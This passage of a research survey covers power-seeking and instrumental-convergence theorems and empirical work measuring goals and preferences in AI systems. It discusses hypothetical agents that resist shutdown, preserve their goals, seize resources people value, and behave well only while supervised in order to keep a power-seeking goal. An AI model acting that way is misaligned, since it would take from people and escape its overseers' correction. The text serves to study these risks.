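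The critic replied that the agent could be shut in a box, where it would keep making choices that affect almost nothing outside but that a sufficiently detailed state would still record. The critic thought a simplicity prior could restore the tendency, since most reward functions that depend on a long log take many bits to describe. Turner found this less obvious, because some rewards for actions are very simple, such as "1 point for trying to flip pixel 1 at every step".

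A simplicity prior also interferes with the counting. A program that relabels a reward function may need to contain a description of the whole environment to pick out the right swap. If this adds 100 bits, the relabelled function gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original, and having many such functions may not make up for it. Shah at first suggested that relabelling would make a reward function only slightly longer, so the results would carry over, but he later withdrew that argument. Simple goals might still tend to favour power, but the orbit theorems don't show that they do.

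### From utility functions to coherent preferences

Turner also connected these counts to coherence. Suppose an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Let φ be a relabelling of the outcomes, and let φ(L) be the lottery L with its outcomes relabelled and its probabilities unchanged. The relabelled agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the original agent prefers φ(L) to φ(M).

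If u represents the original preferences, the relabelled agent's preferences have the utility function

u′(o) = u(φ(o)).

This is because the expected value of u′ under L equals the expected value of u under φ(L). The relabelled preferences therefore satisfy the axioms too. Changing the scale or zero point of u doesn't affect which option is best, so the relabelled preferences correspond one to one with the relabelled utility functions. If 16/17 of the utility functions in an orbit favour pixel 2, then 16/17 of the preference orderings do too.

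Suppose we initially think the agent is equally likely to start with pixel 1 or pixel 2. We then learn that it has coherent preferences and chooses optimally, and we treat all relabelled versions of those preferences as equally likely. In the three-step example, the probability that it starts with pixel 2 rises

- to 16/17 if its preferences are over observation histories,
- to 7/8 if they are over final images, and
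- not at all if they are over action-observation histories.

Coherence is therefore evidence about what an agent will do for some domains of utility but not for others. The assumption about equal likelihood is essential. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that how an agent would behave with relabelled values is little evidence of how it will behave with its own.

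This result helps clarify where Turner and Shah disagreed about Shah's original argument. Turner held that coherence is sometimes enough to support a conclusion about instrumental goals, because any coherence argument already specifies what the agent is coherent over. Shah considered that specification an extra assumption that needs its own argument.

### Resources and indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, take another route, which doesn't involve counting utility functions. They divide the universe into regions and assume that an agent's utility is the sum of what it assigns to each region's final state:

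U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent also has resources, which it can spend in any region to make more actions available there. It is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region has the same utility.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region h but could extract resources from it and recover whatever it used to do so. If these resources would let it achieve more in the other regions than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from h, because doing so loses the agent no utility in h and lets it gain some elsewhere.

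Caring a little about h isn't enough to protect it. Let u be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions without resources from h, and u⁺ what it can achieve with them. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities it assigns to states of h. Every optimal plan still takes resources from h if

u⁺ > u + Δ.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit, whether it is a 0 or a 1, to gain one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care more about some regions than others.

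For example, suppose region h contains 11 and the rest of the universe contains 00. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each 1 outside h and w for each 1 inside it:

| Plan | 1s outside h | 1s in h | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave h alone, and burn one outside bit to change the other | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2w |
| Burn one bit in h to change one outside bit | 1 | 1 | 1 + w |
| Burn both bits in h to change both outside bits | 2 | 0 | 2 |

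If w is less than 1/2, the agent burns everything in h. This matches the inequality, since u⁺ is 2, u is 1 and Δ is 2w.

An agent with a larger w may still change the region. If people live in h and like having some 0s there, an agent that likes 1s will want to change those 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if w is positive, every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in h, because an agent with two 0s could burn one to turn the other into a 1. They conclude that powerful agents of this kind would neither ignore people nor preserve what people value unless the agents' utility functions gave them a reason to. Such an agent would trade with people only if it gained more by trading than by taking what they had.

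Turner's theorems don't require us to say what counts as a resource, but they yield conclusions only about most versions of a goal. To reach a conclusion about every optimal plan for a particular utility function, Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to assume that certain things are resources and that the agent cares little or nothing about the region containing them. Wentworth's work on variables with distant effects might help to identify those resources.

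Both routes also depend on leaving the agent's own actions out of its utility function. Suppose the agent in the bit universe doesn't care how region h ends up (w = 0) but dislikes burning bits there, losing 0.6 utility for each one. Burning both bits gives it 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, while leaving h alone gives it 1, so it leaves h alone.

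## What the power-seeking theorems predict about real agents

A share such as the 16/17 in the pixel example predicts what a particular AI system will do only if the system was about equally likely to end up with any of the relabelled utility functions. The theorems also concern a narrow kind of choice, such as whether to let somebody switch the system off, while arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the system seeking power over people.

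### From avoiding shutdown to seizing power

Thorstad separates three claims that often go by the name of instrumental convergence:

- Goal realization: certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

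Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He hopes to be paid every month, but this is far weaker than a desire to rule the world.

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open. Thorstad argues that they support, at most, the claim that an AI system already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off. That matters for whether anyone could stop such a system, but it is no reason to think a system would try to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An agent can also seek power in their sense without trying to disempower anyone. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power by getting into a good position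 to save them.

### Dreamland

Suppose an agent cares only about the state it ends up in. It can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final state, or it can stay on and settle in any of three others. If the four states have different utilities, staying on is better in 3/4 of the ways of assigning those utilities to the states.

Thorstad replaces the off state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent's options outside Dreamland are unchanged. If Dreamland has nine states, there are twelve final states in all, and 3/4 of the versions now favour going to Dreamland.

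The share depends entirely on how we divide up the final states:

| Division | States after giving up control | States after staying on | Share favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Nine separate Dreamland states | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| All of Dreamland as one state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Only "dreaming" and "awake" | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept the 25%, the danger is easy to fix, because we could build a large Dreamland and teach AI systems about it. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, they can no longer treat every relabelled version as equally likely. They would have to rule out a version that gives one Dreamland state a utility of 10 and its neighbour 0, and then explain why similar versions are acceptable for states outside Dreamland.

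### What a defender can reply

Explaining the difference is more promising. People build AI systems to do things in the world, so their goals will probably distinguish between many outside states but hardly any Dreamland states. Natural latents might also help divide states in a principled way, although they describe an agent's model of the world, not what it wants. Either way, most of the remaining versions favour staying on.

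This reply makes the prediction depend on what developers train their systems to want, so the prediction no longer follows from ignorance about the agent's goals. Anyone who appeals to training has to consider everything else developers train for, including willingness to be switched off. A defender might point out that a company would retrain an agent that left its task to count sheep, but the company would also retrain an agent that refused to stop.

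Thorstad also objects to relabelling itself, however we divide the states, because relabelled versions of an agent's values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1, robbing her −100, blackmailing her −150 and murdering her −500. Of the 24 ways to relabel these values, 18 rank a crime highest. But it isn't just luck that he has none of those 18, and adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making him more dangerous.

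He expects that an AI system with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained on reasonable data, would also be far from most of its relabelled versions. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not, for sensible reasons. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently when it has a task to finish.

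Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the 2026 paper. In an exchange with critics of their work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still cite instrumental convergence as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power. The closest thing to a reply is a 2025 paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which responds to the critics Dmitri Gallow and Thorstad, who had made a similar case in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

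### Three biases of an agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires would be random, and asks what it would then do. He assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, subject to three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to be above that average by some amount as below it by the same amount.
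- Learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices because he doesn't want to exclude preferences about those choices in advance. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to stop to turn humanity into raw material.

Under these assumptions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer plan A to plan B as the reverse, whatever the plans are. If those are its only two plans, we can't predict which it will choose. But if it has more plans, or will face further choices later, its choices are biased in three ways.

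The agent is biased towards plans that leave less to chance. Suppose it has three plans, one with a certain result and two that each amount to a coin toss between two results. If the utilities of all five results come from the same normal distribution, the certain plan is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. An average of two random numbers varies less than a single one, so a gamble is less likely to come out on top. (It is also less likely to come last.)

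The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between prizes a and b, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. If it makes the change, it gets "a with new desires". If it doesn't, it gets whichever it likes better of "a with old desires" and "b with old desires". When the three utilities come from the same distribution, one of the last two is the best in 2/3 of cases, so the agent prefers to keep its desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Gallow's calculation partly avoids this objection, because the agent judges the change by the desires it has beforehand.

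Finally, the agent tends to keep later choices available. Suppose somebody offers it a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. It should wait on the first day unless the first prize is the best of the five, so it waits with probability 4/5. Recording the agent's actions removed this tendency in the pixel example, but it doesn't here, because taking a prize ends the agent's choices.

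An agent may risk its life to keep later choices available. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and, if it survives, face the same decision again. If it can play at most twice, and its desires are random in the same way as before, it plays the first round about 64% of the time. This is because playing leads to more possible plans, and random desires contain no special dislike of death.

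Gallow therefore thinks these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Getting rid of people might reduce the number of choices an agent faces, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. Trying to get rid of them might also leave more to chance, because they could respond unpredictably. And a bias toward an option needn't make that option likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

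The independence assumption seems the weakest part of this model. It implies that an agent that highly values a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to highly value a world with a million and one. Goals that people can describe usually rank similar worlds similarly, which is why resources help with so many of them. Gallow has replied that critics who reject his distribution should say which one to use instead. That is a fair demand, and a simplicity prior meets it only if someone also specifies the language in which goals are described.

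### When more power is more attractive

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the distribution. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and its utility function comes from a distribution that is

- symmetric, so all relabelled versions of a utility function are equally likely,
- regular, so it doesn't exclude any region of the space of utility functions, and
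- almost surely non-uniform, so the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

Utilities needn't be independent. Tarsney then asks how an agent chooses between two positions in the tree. A kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the one with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

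He compares positions by the lotteries they make available:

| A position gives more power than another if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| It offers every lottery the other does, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| It would offer every lottery the other does, and more, after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| It would do so with room to spare in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

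"Room to spare" means that an agent in the stronger position could take the best lottery available in the weaker one and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would want to do that, so it would accept some small risk to reach the stronger position.

Tarsney uses the first two rows to defend familiar examples. If an agent could stay on, do nothing and get the same lottery as if somebody had destroyed it, then survival offers everything that destruction does. This argument works for any number of states, so Dreamland isn't a problem for it, but it depends on the domain of the utility function. If "switched off" and "on but doing nothing" are different outcomes, as they could be for Gallow's agent, neither position offers everything the other does.

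Most real choices open up some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover them all. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, an agent can veto an outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In another, it can boost an outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. Here are the best expected utilities for two kinds of agent:

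| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 0 for one outcome, 1 for the rest | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

All relabelled versions of the easy-to-please agent choose the veto, and all those of the hard-to-please agent choose the boost. Symmetry doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common. A regular distribution can't consist only of one kind, but it can come as close as we like. So whether the veto or the boost gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, depends on how the agents got their utility functions.

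Agents' behavior is easier to predict near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could expect more utility from any other position, and being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. An AI system with a realistic chance of such power would therefore be tempted by it for most utility functions, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up a lot. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many powerful agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

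He also leaves open Thorstad's gap between power and disempowerment. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they agree to whatever toppings any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone losing power. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should consider such a dislike no more likely than a corresponding attraction, so weak and strict convergence could survive. But developers could train an agent to have that dislike, and we would then know something about its preferences. He leaves open how hard alignment will be, and adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

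### Training processes that can be redirected

None of these results assumes that the agent was trained. Turner and Tadepalli account for training by applying retargetability to the whole process that turns a reward function into a policy. If swapping the rewards for two outcomes reliably changes which one the trained agent brings about, the same counting argument applies to the training process.

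One example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards are assigned to the items in the game. Its training therefore isn't retargetable away from that room. Suppose a better method can learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword several rooms away. If it trains an agent to stay for the key because the key is worth more, then swapping the two rewards produces an agent that leaves to get the sword.

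Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, since this flexibility is much of what makes them useful. If so, the tendency to seek power should strengthen as AI improves. They acknowledge that this isn't worrying if the agent shares human interests, or if changing the reward changes only its immediate actions, not the outcomes it pursues.

The count still covers reward functions that somebody could use, but developers choose theirs deliberately. A method that can produce an agent that resists shutdown can often also produce one that accepts it. Retargetability makes the choice of reward function more consequential, but we can't infer from it how developers will choose or whether the agent will learn what they intended.

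### Goals that fit the training data

An agent can behave perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

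They assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set. The rewards for states it never visited in training had no effect on what it did there, so we can relabel them freely without leaving the set. (This seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached those states in training, since a large enough reward there would have made a different action optimal.)

Now put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns the reward of the off state once. If the agent carries on, it can reach other states and return to them again and again. Suppose it reaches one of these on the fifth step and then stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth

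0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + … ≈ 6.6

times the reward of a single immediate visit. If shutting down was optimal, the off state must have had a higher reward than this state. Swapping the two rewards therefore makes carrying on better. With a discount factor of 0.5, all the visits together are worth only 1/8 of an immediate one, and the argument fails.

If n states pass this test, at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour carrying on as favour shutting down. With three such states, at least 3/4 of the goals in each orbit favour carrying on, ignoring ties. This share doesn't depend on which goal the training reward was meant to teach.

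Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. Their result depends heavily on two of them. The first is that rewards can't be negative, so an agent never gains anything by ending a run. If it lost a point at every step, it might do better by stopping. The second is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Their setting also requires that the off state never came up in training. If developers include shutdown in training, its reward is no longer free to vary, and the swap may no longer give a training-compatible goal. Splitting the off state into a Dreamland would change the count here as well.

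### Reward is not necessarily the goal

Turner has since sharply criticized this use of the theorems. Turner and Tadepalli already mention, in a footnote, his 2022 argument that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that try to maximize reward. In common training methods, the reward for a behaviour determines how strongly an update reinforces that behaviour. These updates change the network but need not put a copy of the reward function inside it, just as a dog that learned to sit for biscuits need not have the goal of maximizing biscuits.

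Turner objected to the training-compatible goal set on similar grounds, using an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent tended to head for that corner and to look for cheese when it got there. Nearly all reward functions that fit the training data predict neither behaviour, because they can assign any value to unfamiliar mazes. A goal drawn at random from the set could just as well have sent the agent to the bottom left. Turner had expected roughly this behaviour, on the simple assumption that the agent would develop motivations related to whatever had accompanied reward.

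This is good evidence that trained agents don't get their goals by a uniform draw, so the 3/4 isn't the probability that a trained agent resists shutdown. Krakovna agreed that the set can't predict how an agent will generalize, but argued that we can still predict power-seeking without knowing the exact goal, because seeking power would help with most goals training could plausibly produce. She thought the motivations Turner described would probably lead to some power-seeking too. That may be right, but the argument then depends on what those motivations are. An agent that likes the top-right corner has a reason to avoid shutdown if it wants to be there as long as possible, but much less reason if it only tends to turn right and go up.

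A defender could also drop the assumption that goals are random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training itself may favour goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goal behind its good behaviour. This argument doesn't need relabelled utility functions, so neither Dreamland nor Thorstad's old lady counts against it. But it assumes that the agent already has a far-reaching goal and understands that it is in training, and experiments would have to show whether real systems are like that.

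## Measuring goals and preferences in AI systems

To test whether a trained system has a certain kind of goal, researchers have to decide which outcomes the goal could be about and which utility functions over those outcomes to consider. They can then check how well these functions predict the system's behavior. The predictions also have to beat some baseline, just as economists compare real shoppers with imaginary ones who spend at random.

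### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score. Like Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, the score rests on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, but its baseline is pure chance.

In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. We can calculate its score in three steps.

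1. Choose something the mouse might care about, such as whether it gets the cheese. Let the utility be 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Work out how a mouse with this utility function would behave at every level of skill. For each average utility it could achieve, take the most random policy with that average, so that we assume nothing else about the mouse. These policies choose each direction with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β × utility. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with infinite β always gets the cheese.
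3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss.

The score is therefore

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)].

The best β for this mouse is ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 80% of moving towards the cheese. Its score is

0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

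A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the scores, because halving β cancels it out.

If we don't know the utility function, we can use the highest score that any function of the chosen variables achieves. The choice of variables then matters a great deal:

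| Mouse | Utility over whether it gets the cheese | Utility over which side it ends up on | Utility over where the cheese was and which way it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

The last column covers everything the mouse observes and does, so Shah's recipe works there and all four deterministic policies get the top score. When utility depends on the cheese alone, only two do (always approaching and always fleeing). For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If we leave out a variable that the system does optimize for, the score may be misleadingly low.

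They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's outcomes is at least as high as its score for next week's. We can therefore find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for long-term outcomes. But we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's outcomes whether the system pursues them for their own sake.

The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent walks past a cliff to a goal, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The utility functions were defined over the agent's position and could be any that a small neural network can represent. The best utility function scored 26.1 when agents acted at random 10% of the time and about 0.1 when they did so 90% of the time.

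The environment's own reward scored only 2.4 for the agents that acted at random 10% of the time. This is probably because the method assumes that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these agents were as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

In a second experiment, the agents behaved optimally but the size of the goal area varied. The environment's reward scored 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four, since more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. The best utility function the search found scored between 32 and 36 throughout. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their moves better than the reward they were maximizing.

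These scores cover situations the agent already encounters, so a utility function with a high score may still fail to predict what the agent does elsewhere. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and then visit different parts of the grid.

### Comparing two ways to produce a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy is likely to have come about. We could pick a policy at random, or we could draw a random reward function and pick a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The measure of goal-directedness is the ratio

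G(π) = P(π | optimizing a random reward) / P(π | picking at random).

In the three-state world with a reward at every step, only three of the 27 policies can be the unique optimum. If we consider only exactly optimal policies, each of the three has a probability of 1/3 under the first method and 1/27 under the second, so G is 9. For the other 24 policies, G is 0.

In larger environments, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from optimizing a reward, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A variant compares ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero in most places and so favour policies that plan further ahead.

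The classifier was tested on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that rarely stayed in the same state and kept many moves available looked more goal-directed, which fits Turner and colleagues' theorems. But this result also assumes that goals are random, so an agent trained to guard one spot would look undirected.

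They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token, and others from only one random token per text, as a rough analogue of sparse rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could still rank them correctly when the fine-tuning used a different set of maths problems. It ranked models that had learned from ten tokens between these two groups. This is evidence that the classifier detects how a model was trained, but it doesn't show that some copies had goals and others didn't, since all were learning to predict text.

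### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and their question applies to all such measures. In their general version, one goal consists of n conditions, and another consists of the same conditions plus one more. If the extra condition was met in every situation we observed, both goals fit the behaviour equally well.

For example, if all the cheese in the experiment is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" both score 0.69 for the mouse that always finds the cheese. Offering the mouse brie would separate these two goals, but not "get cheese" from "get cheese in this grid". For the agent on the cliff, the narrower goal even scored higher than the true one.

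This is a good objection to treating the score as an objective fact about the mouse. It matters less for prediction, where we only need to separate goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations we expect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

Looking inside the system doesn't remove the ambiguity. A mouse might search for something yellow and reliably find cheese without representing cheese. Different systems may also implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

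That experiment seems weak evidence against internal measurements in general, since networks with very different weights can behave identically. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports more success with activations. Simple classifiers, called linear probes, predicted which of two tasks the models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. The probes also identified a direction in the activations that tracked the models' preferences as prompts and situations changed. But a probe trained on choices between tasks can't distinguish a preference for a task itself from a preference for something that always comes with it.

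### Utility Engineering

Researchers can also ask language models which outcomes they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and it had to answer A or B.

The utility function is defined over described states of the world and can assign them any numbers. The claim that a system maximizes utility still has empirical content because each outcome, such as a kayak, must count as the same outcome whatever the alternative is, as in economists' tests.

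A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model. Each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes and only 1,000 numbers to fit, so the fit could easily have been poor.

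Fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In randomly sampled triples of outcomes, the probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if the choice between each pair were random. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a lottery to equal the average utility of its prizes, and the two were closer in larger models.

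Another test resembles Wentworth's check on intermediate values. It used 20 small processes, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two final ones, with different probabilities. The value that larger models placed on a starting situation more closely matched the value they placed on its likely outcomes. This pattern did not hold when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when working hard made a promotion less likely.

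Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. However, larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't grow with scale. But these are ratings of described outcomes, and a model could rank them consistently by predicting what some imagined person would say, without the ranking affecting what it does when given a task.

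Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That rate is far above chance if there were many paintings to choose from, but the models were still answering questions about their preferences.

### Wording and the order of options

To test whether the rankings depended on details of the prompt, Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels, and inserted the questions into long records of software work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings were strongly correlated across these versions.

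The order of the options sometimes affected the models' answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. The researchers averaged over both orders, so a model that always answered A was treated as having a 50% chance of choosing either outcome. This improved predictions of held-out choices, and they concluded that models use a fixed letter to express indifference.

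The improvement doesn't establish that explanation, because averaging would also cancel a meaningless bias towards one letter. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task where models had to follow one of two conflicting specifications. Order had little effect in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, where models had little preference between the two kinds of specification, they favoured the second option more strongly. A small, constant bias would also produce this result, since it matters most when the options are nearly tied.

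Averaging also makes the test easier to pass. A model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent between all 500 outcomes, like the shopper who is indifferent among all bundles, and equal utilities would fit its answers perfectly. So it matters that larger models were also more decisive.

Other changes of context can have larger effects. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites several studies, including *Alignment Revisited* (2025), as evidence that models' choices can vary with how researchers ask, what persona a model adopts and how the task is presented.

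### Do stated preferences predict actions?

If a model's utilities describe its preferences, they should help predict its behaviour in tasks where it isn't asked about those preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with five frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. The models' choices between pairs of recipients correlated closely with their direct rankings (0.91 to 0.92).

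These preferences predicted which recipient a model would advise a user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This test is close to the original question, since the model again chooses between the same two recipients. More surprisingly, all five models more often refused to give advice when they preferred the recipients less.

The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks in which the models acted as agents, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preferences on performance.

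Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the utility measurements with seven recent models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which prompt had produced it.

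| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, although the other three show that the models could vary the quality of their essays and that the judges noticed. Larger differences in utility didn't change the first result, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. So the utilities didn't predict how well the models wrote, even though they predicted one kind of choice very well.

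A defender of the utilities could reply that even a perfect expected-utility maximizer works harder for an outcome only if it believes the effort will make that outcome more likely. A model that doesn't believe in the sponsor has no reason to try harder for 1,000 lives than for none. In the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, one commenter suggested that the prompts hadn't properly conveyed the stakes, but admitted that this is hard to do realistically in an essay contest. The reply was that more explicit prompts would reveal to the models what the researchers wanted to see.

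The models responded to harmful outcomes even though the sponsor was equally imaginary, which counts somewhat against this defence. But training to avoid helping with harmful projects could explain that response without any weighing of outcomes. There is also some contrary evidence from *Value Leakage* (2026), in which how long models persisted at an agentic task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence may respond to preferences in ways that essay quality doesn't.

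### Inferring utilities from decisions

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about a model's beliefs by measuring them as well. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely each possibility is and what decision it would make, then look for the utilities that best explain its decisions.

For example, suppose a model recommends treatment when it thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, but not when it thinks the chance is 20%. If it minimizes expected cost, it recommends treatment when

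P(ill) × cost of missing the illness > P(healthy) × cost of needless treatment.

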